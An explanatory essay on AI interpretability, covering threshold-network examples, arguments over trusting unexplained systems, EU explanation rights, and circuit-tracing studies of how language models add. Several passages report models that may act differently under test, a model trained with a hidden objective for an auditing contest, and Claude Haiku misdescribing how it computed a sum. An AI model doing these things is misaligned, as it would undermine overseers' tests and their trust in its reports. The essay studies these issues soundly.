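A staircase lamp is a simple example of how someone can know a system's parts and its task without knowing its method. The lamp has one switch at the bottom of the stairs and one at the top, and it is lit when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or. Here, 1 means that a switch is up or the lamp is lit, and 0 means that a switch is down or the lamp is dark.

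The simplest artificial neuron is a threshold unit. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold t, and 0 if it is not. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet these conditions:

- With both switches down, the sum is 0 and the lamp must be dark, so t must be at least 0.
- With only one switch up, the lamp must be lit, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t.
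- With both switches up, the lamp must be dark, so w₁ + w₂ must not be greater than t.

No weights can do this. If w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. Logistic regression on the same two inputs fails for the same reason if a probability above one half counts as "lit", since it also compares a weighted sum with a fixed number.

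Three units can do it. Two take the switches as inputs, and the third takes the outputs of those two. In one such network, unit A outputs 1 when the sum of the switches is greater than 0.5, meaning at least one is up. Unit B outputs 1 when the sum is greater than 1.5, meaning both are up. The third unit lights the lamp when A minus B is greater than 0.5, meaning at least one switch is up but not both.

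A second network has the same layout but different numbers. Unit C outputs 1 when the first switch minus the second is greater than 0.5, and unit D outputs 1 when the second minus the first is greater than 0.5. The third unit lights the lamp when C plus D is greater than 0.5. Its method can be described as "first without second, or second without first".

| First switch | Second switch | A: at least one | B: both | C: first without second | D: second without first | Lamp in either network |
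|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two networks have the same kind of parts in the same arrangement, and they perform the same task. If a training program had found their numbers, it could have used the same four examples for both. Someone who knew all of that would still not know which method a particular network used. (Different numbers don't always mean a different method. Doubling every weight and threshold in the first network changes nothing about how it works.)

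The method makes no difference as long as the switches are only up or down, so an inspector who tested all four combinations would report that the networks were identical. But suppose somebody replaces the switches with sliders and sets both to 0.5. In the first network the sum is 1, so A is active, B is not, and the lamp is lit. In the second network both differences are 0, so the lamp is dark.

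They also break differently. If B fails and always outputs 0, the lamp is wrongly lit when both switches are up. If D fails in the same way, the lamp is wrongly dark when only the second switch is up.

Both methods are easy to put into words, which helps here, but a large network may use a method that nobody has thought of. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who develop their techniques on simple cases risk finding only the kinds of mechanism they already expected.

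### What Guest and colleagues could answer

Guest and colleagues could reply that the staircase networks support their view. Nothing in either network is hidden, anybody with a pencil can work out what each unit does, and a chatbot only involves more of the same arithmetic. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a network contains something beyond arithmetic. But the understanding came from doing the pencil work. Someone who had the nine weights and thresholds but had not worked through the cases would not have known the method. Similarly, knowing how to multiply two primes does not tell anyone the prime factors of a given 600-digit number. Nobody has finished the corresponding work for a large language model. Gyges suspects that for some networks nobody could, because the shortest correct account of what the network does might be as long as the network itself.

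Another reply is that "either, but not both" is only a human interpretation of the arithmetic, and that the networks themselves contain only sums. The sliders are evidence against this, because the two descriptions lead to different predictions about a case that nobody had tested, and each prediction is correct for its own network.

The preprint's remark about data suggests a third reply, that the two networks may differ only in what they have stored. But both could have learned from the same four rows. Zakai makes this argument with chess. Larger networks trained on the same games often play better, so the games alone don't determine the result. It also depends on how the network compresses them, and a way of compressing data is an algorithm. Zakai concludes that the two vocabularies are equivalent, and that in either one an important part is still unknown.

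Zakai also alters the database comparison to show what it leaves out. In the altered version, a database records chess positions and who went on to win from each. Its developer adds a feature that, when a position is missing, searches the possible moves two deep and reports the result without indicating that it came from a search. A user who gets an answer can't tell whether it came from the records or from the search. Documentation would resolve this for an ordinary database, because a person wrote the feature, but no such documentation exists for a trained network.

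Their best reply may be that experts understand a kind of machine without understanding every example of it, as a mechanic understands diesel engines without having seen the wear inside each one. This is a reasonable use of "understand". But a mechanic who understands diesel engines in general knows what the fuel pump does in any of them, whereas someone who understands threshold units in general does not thereby know that unit C detects "first without second".

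The two camps disagree partly because, as Zakai notes, they use the word "mechanistic" differently. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability, adopts the philosophers Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition, in which a mechanism performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. Guest and colleagues can say that the layout and the arithmetic satisfy this definition. Interpretability researchers would say that "multiplies and adds" is too general to count as the operation of unit C, because it also describes A, B and D.

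### Words and facts

No experiment could settle whether knowing the parts, the task and the training procedure counts as "understanding". Zakai accepts that the preprint's definition isn't wrong and says only that scientists also use the word in other valid ways. The two sides disagree about "design" in the same way. Guest and colleagues write that "we designed and built" these models, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "we don't design neural networks". Both statements are true, the first of the architecture and the second of the weights.

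"Mysterianism" is a poor label for most of the people Guest and colleagues criticise. The philosopher Boge, writing with Paul Grünke, distinguishes three kinds of process: those whose relevant elements are not all known, those whose elements a given person cannot know, and those whose elements no one can know. A mysterian about the mind thinks it is something like the third kind, whereas Amodei expects researchers to close the gap in understanding.

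The evidence is mixed for the charge that people say they don't understand these models in order to sell them. The charge may well be true of some executives, though a motive to sell would not make their statement false. But researchers were already saying the same thing when Yarkoni criticised them, six years before ChatGPT. *Toward a Science of Intelligence* (Ganguli, 2026), published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, states that "we hardly understand how it works". *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that even computer scientists struggle to say why a system produces a certain output for a given input. Academics can have their own motives. Ganguli is calling for a new science of intelligence, and the case for one would be weaker if existing sciences already explained it.

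Zakai also quotes Guest and colleagues as writing that neural networks "can only but provide correlations". The staircase lamp tests this claim. Suppose that all four combinations of switch positions are equally common. The lamp is then lit half the time whether the first switch is up or down, so the correlation between that switch and the lamp is zero. The same is true of the other switch. Yet a network of three units predicts correctly every time whether the lamp is lit. Guest and colleagues could say that they meant correlation in a wider sense, which covers any pattern in the data, including one that involves both switches at once. The lamp would not refute that claim, but the claim would no longer describe how a network finds or uses the pattern, and even the two very different methods in the table would both count as correlation.

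Guest and colleagues say that experts grasp the "computational properties" of these systems. This is true if it means that experts know the layout, the arithmetic and the training objective. If it means that developers can state the procedures their trained models use, the preprint's list of known things does not support it. Somebody at OpenAI or Anthropic would have to be able to explain how the weights produce an unwarranted compliment, as anyone can now explain the half-set sliders. A developer might find that explanation by investigating the trained network, but could not get it from the design.

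## Whether a system must be explained before people rely on it

People have to decide whether to act on a model's answers long before anyone knows how it produces them. A developer who can't explain an answer may still know how often such answers are right. Some philosophers and engineers think a good track record is enough. Others hold that nobody should rely on an unexplained system when a mistake could deprive someone of liberty or life. Most of this debate developed around software that does one job, such as rating borrowers or reading medical scans, and parts of it don't apply well to chatbots.

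### Relying on a record

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend the first view for computer simulations, such as those that forecast epidemics. A large simulation has more steps than any person could follow or check. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could hardly ever believe one.

Durán and Formanek base their solution on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, rather than by luck from an unreliable one, the next cup will probably be good too. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works. Durán and Formanek apply this theory to software and call the result computational reliabilism.

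Goldman's theory requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek ask for more, because scientists do have to defend their methods, and they list four sources of evidence:

- Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and one of travel between regions, agreed closely on when infections would peak. They differed by 5 to 10 per cent on how many people would fall ill.
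- The techniques used to build the program have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the program's assumptions and results. Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself, since experts have their own quirks.

Durán's *Beyond Transparency* extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general, but there is less of this evidence for chatbots. Developers can verify that the chips multiply correctly, but no equation defines a good answer to a legal question. Validation works where somebody can check the answers. Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between the two flu models, because companies train their chatbots on much of the same public text and the chatbots can share a mistake. Each model also has only a short history of use.

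The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in 2019. For half a century, doctors have prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods, and it is still uncertain why it works. London also argued, more unusually, that trusting explanations has hurt patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by cutting away as much tissue as possible, because a plausible theory of the disease implied that this would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

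London argues that regulators should treat medical software much as they treat drugs. They should approve it only for the decisions it has been tested on, compare it with current care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and keep checking it after release. London calls a blanket preference for simple models "a lethal prejudice", because some patients would go undiagnosed if a hospital chose a less accurate program so that people could follow it.

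Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people who ask for it often want something else, such as an assurance that a system doesn't discriminate. There may be a more direct way to get that assurance. For example, an auditor can test whether a lender's program treats men and women alike by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in sex. An account of the program's internal causes might not help at all. Krishnan compares such an account to the reply of someone who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes "how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper).

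Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to explaining a model by working upwards from its neurons and the circuits they form. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind fills perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also think the method has a poor record. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in a 70-billion-weight model, and those neurons did it less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Another technique, for finding features, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

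Hendrycks and Hiscott's verdict that the returns are "roughly nonexistent" dates from May 2025, so it doesn't account for the results on Qwen3-32B that Cammarata reported in October 2026. The argument from length is also weaker than it looks. A doctor may only need to know whether the software mistakes scars for tumours, and that answer could fit in a sentence even if a full description of the network would fill a library. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't think testing is enough either. They want researchers to study patterns of activity across many neurons at once and use them, for example, to make models more honest.

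### Refusing to rely without an explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin opposes both the use of black-box models in high-stakes decisions and most attempts to explain them afterwards. A common method is to fit a second, simpler model to the black box's answers and present it as the explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin's best-known paper, argues that such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead. If the simpler model always matched the original, it could replace it. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and a person affected by a decision can't tell which group their case falls into.

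Rudin prefers models that people can read from the start. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to help estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues used records from Florida to train a model that consists of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can check the rules against their file, and would notice if a clerk had typed the wrong number of offences.

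This undercuts London's choice between accuracy and clarity, at least where the evidence is structured data such as ages and numbers of offences. It doesn't help with language, since nobody has a list of rules that can summarise a contract. For chatbots, Rudin's advice amounts to not using them for decisions that a simpler model could make just as well. A bank could use a chatbot to draft its letters and a short scoring table to decide who gets a loan.

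London and the defenders of readable models disagree about a study of pneumonia by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who trained several models on hospital records to predict which patients would die. The most accurate was a neural network, but a readable model trained on the same records contained the odd rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care lowered their risk of dying. A hospital that used such predictions to decide who could go home would have taken that care away. Testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because its predictions would have been right.

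London answers that the predictions were accurate for patients who receive standard care, and that the mistake would be using them to answer a different question, which nobody had tested. That is correct, but someone first has to notice that the questions differ. Caruana and colleagues noticed because they could read one of their models. A trial of the actual decision would also have revealed the problem, but it would have put the patients sent home at risk.

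What counts as an explanation depends on its purpose. In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and data involved. An engineer who suspects that a faulty chip spoiled one answer needs a record of that run. A regulator who wants to know what a system will do next year needs functional transparency, which developers of language models mostly lack.

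Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires this functional kind of knowledge, because nobody can test every input. The vocabulary of 100,278 tokens mentioned earlier allows about 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten tokens. They give the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text and had a flaw that ordinary tests missed. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the error and made similar ones predictable. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

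A tester could have found this fault by sticking a misleading label on an apple, without examining any neurons. But photographs of fruit rarely include misleading labels, so a tester who chose pictures at random might never have found it. Knowing about the neurons helps a tester decide what to try.

Kästner and Crook also cite the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, under which people overseeing a high-risk system should "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations. They take this to require detailed knowledge of how the trained system is organised, but a good list of weaknesses found by testing could also satisfy the wording.

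### A refused phone contract

European law already gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a machine alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover a chatbot's restaurant recommendation, which has no such effects.

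In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A few months earlier Biltgen (2024), a judge at the court, had said in a speech that the opacity of such systems demands more and more "blind trust" from the people they affect. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency gave her a score that, according to NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, showed excellent credit. It added that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting".

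A court in Vienna asked an expert what the agency should give CK. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency had used the same rule throughout.

The European court, by contrast, requires the agency to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Giving her the algorithm alone would not be enough, because it isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency thinks the information includes trade secrets, it must give them to a court or a data protection authority, which decides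 how much she may see.

A company that can't explain how its model works could still partly explain a decision by running the model again with altered data, which doesn't require interpreting the model's weights. Suppose a lender's system rejects a woman who earns €24,000 and has had three addresses in two years. The system still rejects her when the lender raises the income to €30,000, but accepts her when the lender keeps the original income and reduces the number of addresses to one. The lender can then tell her that the number of addresses made the difference, and she can reply that two of them belong to somebody else with her name.

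It is uncertain whether this would satisfy the court. Reruns show how the result varies with the data, but the court also asked for the procedure the company actually applied. *What do organisations need to disclose to individuals about AI and automated decisions* (2025), an article by lawyers in Data Protection Report, said it was unclear what companies with black-box models would have to provide, and that even costly explanations might only be approximate. With a language model, the lender would also need to keep the exact version of the model and the system prompt, and to repeat each run many times because of the random draw. Asking the model for its reasons would be easier, but the reply might not match the computation that produced the result.

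The rule on trade secrets helps only when the company has an explanation to hand over, as a credit agency with a formula does.

The court was willing to accept an explanation of what would have changed one decision. Kästner and Crook consider this sort of explanation too narrow for safety, since it doesn't show how the system will behave in new conditions. CK needed to challenge a decision a company had already made about her, while an airport needs to know what its scanner will miss next year. Someone who says AI "must be explainable" could have either need in mind.

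### What 3,000 clean tests prove

If tested reliability is to replace explanation, the tests have to establish a low enough rate of failure. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of requests, and that testers try n requests drawn at random from those it will meet in use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 per cent:

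(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

The rule of three puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate at 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent, after 3,000 tests without a failure. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 tests would all pass less than one time in 20. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

If a popular chatbot answers a billion requests, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a million failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean tests aren't enough to establish that. Testers would need three million clean tests to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, and a billion requests could still produce a thousand failures.

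London could fairly reply that the system should be compared with the alternative. If human experts get the same task wrong 1 per cent of the time, they make ten million mistakes in a billion cases, so a system that makes at most one million is a great improvement. This argument works when the mistakes are of similar kinds. Humphreys has objected that a single grave error, such as a face-recognition program identifying the wrong person as a criminal, can be enough reason to stop calling a system reliable, even though it barely changes the statistics.

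The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If testers write 100 questions and reword each in 30 ways, but the system always gets all the versions of a question right or all of them wrong, they have in effect run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 per cent.

A change in the requests can make the bound useless. A medical chatbot might always give the wrong dose for one rare drug, which comes up in one request out of 10,000. The chance that 3,000 random requests include none about this drug is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74 per cent, so the testers will probably miss the fault. The failure rate is 0.01 per cent, well inside the bound. If an outbreak of the disease that the drug treats then raises its share to one request in 20, the failure rate becomes 5 per cent, fifty times the bound, although the chatbot has not changed. Durán and Formanek similarly warn that a method with a good history in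 one field may be unreliable in another.

Tests are even less informative if a system behaves differently during them. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to detect official emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. On the road, some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. More official tests would not have revealed this. Training could give a language model a similar tendency without anyone intending it, and some models already write in their intermediate text that they seem to be in a test. If a model does behave differently under test, the rule of three limits only its failure rate in tests.

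Outside researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached. That was also testing, so a reliabilist can reply that developers should check models during real use. But developers would then learn about some failures only after they had happened.

Whether people can responsibly rely on an unexplained system depends heavily on whether anyone can catch its mistakes in time. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. If the same software controls a weapon that fires by itself, the person may die. Wood and Rebera conclude that people with well-trained judgement can use some opaque systems responsibly. A review of the arguments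 about medicine, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act alone, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation. This compromise works only if the person can check the output independently. A user who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may have nothing like the guard's video to compare the answer with.

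### Trusting people, and believing false explanations

Patients trust surgeons without a scan of the surgeon's brain, as Altman's answer in Geneva implied. AI Frontiers adds that people often struggle to explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over the one beside it. If unexplained judgement is acceptable in people, anyone who holds the second view needs a reason to be stricter with machines.

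There are reasons to ask for more evidence about a language model than about a surgeon. A surgeon has passed examinations, worked under supervision and can lose the right to practise. Patients also have a rough idea of how people fail, and know that a tired surgeon is more dangerous than a rested one. Dealing with people doesn't prepare anyone for a language model, which can write an excellent legal memo and then miscount the letters in a list. And a careless surgeon harms only their own patients, while a flaw in a model is present in every copy. But these reasons don't show that the evidence must be an explanation of what happens inside the model.

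People in authority have to give reasons. A judge writes a judgment, and an appeal court can check it against the law and the facts without knowing what went on in the judge's brain. This supports Krishnan's suggestion that people who ask for an explanation often want a justification. A bank could similarly justify refusing a loan by showing that the applicant's debts exceeded a published limit, even if a black box had flagged the application.

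A false explanation can be worse than none, because it gives people confidence they shouldn't have. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, often look convincing. AI Frontiers reports that some of these methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced parts of the network with random numbers. Maps from those methods would look just as convincing for a broken network. In another case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences.

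People therefore have to test explanations as well, and the same statistics apply. An explanation that correctly predicts what a model does in 3,000 randomly chosen cases could still be wrong in up to 0.1 per cent of cases. But an explanation can direct testers to the cases most likely to prove it wrong, as the two descriptions of the staircase lamp did with half-set sliders. Even a true explanation may be incomplete. If researchers find the mechanism that makes a model refuse to help with weapons, another part of the network may still be able to override it.

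### Evidence that would decide between them

Researchers could compare the two approaches by training models to have faults that appear only under rare conditions. One group could only send the models requests and read their replies. A second group, with the same time and money, could also examine the models' internal workings. If the second group found more faults without raising more false alarms, that would be evidence that explanations improve safety. Anthropic ran a small contest like this in 2025, using a model its researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, and a fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. Because the successful teams could search the training data, the result doesn't show how much examining the network helped them.

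Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. Predictions about new settings would be stronger evidence. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical software is a problem partly because it can prevent a model from working as well in new places as in old ones. Before a hospital in another country adopts such a model, people who have studied its workings and people who have only its test results could each write down where they expect it to fail. A year later, the hospital's records would show which group had been right. If the group with only the test results did as well, year after year, there would be little reason to delay a useful system until somebody could explain it.

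A randomised trial could settle the dispute between London and Rudin for a single medical task. Some doctors would use an accurate black box and others a readable model, and the researchers would compare how many patients recovered in each group. Testing the models' accuracy on old records isn't enough, because doctors may ignore a correct warning they don't understand or accept a wrong one that comes with a persuasive reason. Separate experiments have studied the second problem.

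None of these studies would defeat CK's claim. Even if Dun & Bradstreet's scores were right 99.9 per cent of the time, she could be the exception, and the law gives her the information so she can argue that she is. Experiments could show which kinds of information help people in her position find a mistake, but legislators and courts have to decide how much a company owes to someone it has turned away.

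## How a model adds two numbers, and what finding out required

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published an explanation of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight chatbot the company had released the previous October, computes 36 + 59 internally. This sum is a good test of whether knowing a model's parts and its task is enough to understand it. Everybody knows what addition is, and the researchers had every weight and could record every multiplication, but before the study they did not know how the model got 95. It could have memorised the answer, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could also have carried the 1, as children learn to do at school, or used a method nobody had thought of. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the work, Anthropic wrote that the strategies models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

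### A stand-in that people can read

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method. Haiku has two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token to another, as when "baseball" affects the list for "bat". The layers between them work on each token separately, and these contain the neurons. The researchers thought the neurons were too mixed up to interpret (Cammarata has since disputed this), so they trained a second network to imitate those layers using features instead. The training program tried to make this total as small as possible:

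mismatch with the original layers' outputs + penalty for active features

The penalty matters because a person can't follow millions of things at once. The largest stand-in for Haiku had 30 million features, but on average only 235 were active on any one token.

In tests that excluded the easiest cases, the best stand-in for a smaller research model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make up the difference. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The researchers also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine where each token gets its information, without explaining them.

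Next, a program draws a graph of how features influence each other. It multiplies the activity of each feature by the weight that connects it to a later one. If a feature has an activity of 2 and the connecting weight is 1.5, it contributes 3 to the later feature. The later feature is active if the contributions it receives add up to more than its threshold. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program removes the least important features. This typically cuts the number of features to a tenth, but the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. The remaining graph is still too large to read, so people group similar features by hand and label them.

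The graph describes the stand-in, which might reach the same answer as Haiku by a different route. The last step is therefore to suppress a group of features in Haiku itself and see whether its later activity and its answer change as the graph predicts.

### About 92, ending in 5

The researchers could check their labels unusually well for addition because they ran all 10,000 sums. They plotted each feature's activity on a square, with the first number along one side and the second along the other. A feature for sums of about 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for certain last digits appears as a regular grid of dots.

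*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes two parallel paths that Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for "about 36 plus about 60", which activates one for "about 92". The other path deals only with last digits. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which is something like an entry in a memorised table, activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

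This procedure doesn't need to carry a 1, because the rough estimate already includes the extra ten. The school method needs the carry because it adds the tens separately. In this simplified picture, the procedure works as long as the estimate is within five of the right answer. An estimate of 89 would have been too low and led to 85.

Ameisen and colleagues also show why a network like this needs the table entries. Suppose that one feature had to detect sums of exactly 5 directly from the two numbers. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Call the first number's contribution p and the second number's q. Then

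(p₁ + q₄) + (p₂ + q₃) = (p₁ + q₃) + (p₂ + q₄)

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. This is the same problem as the staircase lamp, and the solution is also an intermediate step. One could therefore have worked out from the design alone that the model must have such a step, but not that it would be a table of last digits alongside a rough estimate.

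The model also uses the table entry in places that don't look like sums. The journal *Polymer* numbers its volumes so that adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year. When Haiku was completing a citation of volume 36, the feature for 6 plus 9 was active, and the model predicted 1995. The researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, and the prediction changed to 1998. The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 was likely to last 39 minutes.

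### Taking away the 6

When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Haiku confidently answered 98. Adding the remaining digit to itself doesn't explain both this answer and the 91 that Haiku gave when they suppressed the 9 instead. The sum 9 + 9 does end in 8, but 6 + 6 ends in 2, not 1. Ameisen and colleagues warn readers not to make too much of such numbers.

The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. The suppression results are better evidence against it. Suppressing a last digit disrupted the whole last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, including the feature for "about 92". Suppressing the rough sizes didn't affect the last-digit path. In the school method, the tens depend on whether the ones carry, so the two paths would not be so independent.

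Even with arithmetic, the researchers made mistakes when they had only ordinary text to go on. They labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 tended to come next. They found the error from the plots of 10,000 sums. Nobody can plot every request a model might refuse or every business plan it might praise, and Ameisen and colleagues expect labels in those areas to be much less reliable.

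### What Claude said it had done

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before. The reply described a correct way to add, but not the one the model had used.

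Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition by different processes. Training favoured whatever weights gave the right sums. The explanations imitate those in the training text, and people who write about addition carry the 1. (A model that writes out the carrying before it answers is in a different position, because it then receives its own working as input.)

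This reply shows that a user can't learn what happened inside a model from a fluent and mathematically correct account alone. The developers had to look at the model's features to find out. Because this is one reply from one model, it can't show how often such accounts are false.

### Rules of thumb or a clock

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied addition, along with other arithmetic, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined single neurons in four models whose weights are public, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to produce correct answers. One neuron was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. For 226 − 68, it makes the right answer, 158, more likely, but also thirty other numbers. Other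 neurons raise the likelihood of different sets of numbers that include 158, and together they make 158 the most likely answer.

The researchers sorted 91 per cent of the most important neurons into simple rules like this one. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, because other rules still helped. Slightly more neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong, but those neurons did less to promote the right answer. The researchers had suspected instead that mistakes occurred where too few rules applied.

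Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and Llama 3.1-8B, and their account sounds very different. They found that the models represent numbers on a kind of helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and other parts go round in circles, returning to the start after every 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add two numbers, the model in effect adds their angles, as if turning the hand of a clock. For 36 + 59 this gives:

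| Circle repeats every | Angle per unit | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 |

The other circles help because neighbouring numbers on the last one are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of ten, neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same weakness in a small network that adds on a clock. With a single circle, 12 and 14 score nearly as high as the correct answer, 13. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once.

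Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by putting it into GPT-J, an older open model, in place of the model's own representation of a number. On their measure of how far this restored the right answer, the helix scored 7.21 and the original representation 8.34. They could not find out how the model combines two positions to get a third. They suspect that it uses a rule from trigonometry,

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

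but they could not isolate that calculation. They also allow that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses together.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides this research into algorithmic and heuristic accounts, but the findings conflict less than those labels suggest. A neuron that is active for even numbers could be responding to the circle of two, and one that is active for results in a certain range could be responding to a section of the line. Haiku's two paths resemble a coarse and a fine circle. Ameisen and colleagues consider the clock account complementary to their own, because it starts from how a model represents numbers and theirs starts from the steps of the calculation. However, they also found features that circles don't describe well, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

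Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connected the two accounts in Llama 3.1-8B. They found that 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer, do the adding. The neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum for a circle of a different size. So single neurons with simple patterns of activity can also be parts of the clock.

Feucht and colleagues asked the model questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When the researchers copied the activity for the sum from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered with that sum, sometimes with an extra hundred, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never with a month. Earlier research had shown that language models represent the months in a circle of twelve. This model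 did too, and anyone who had stopped after finding the circle would have wrongly concluded that the model gets its answer by moving six places round it.

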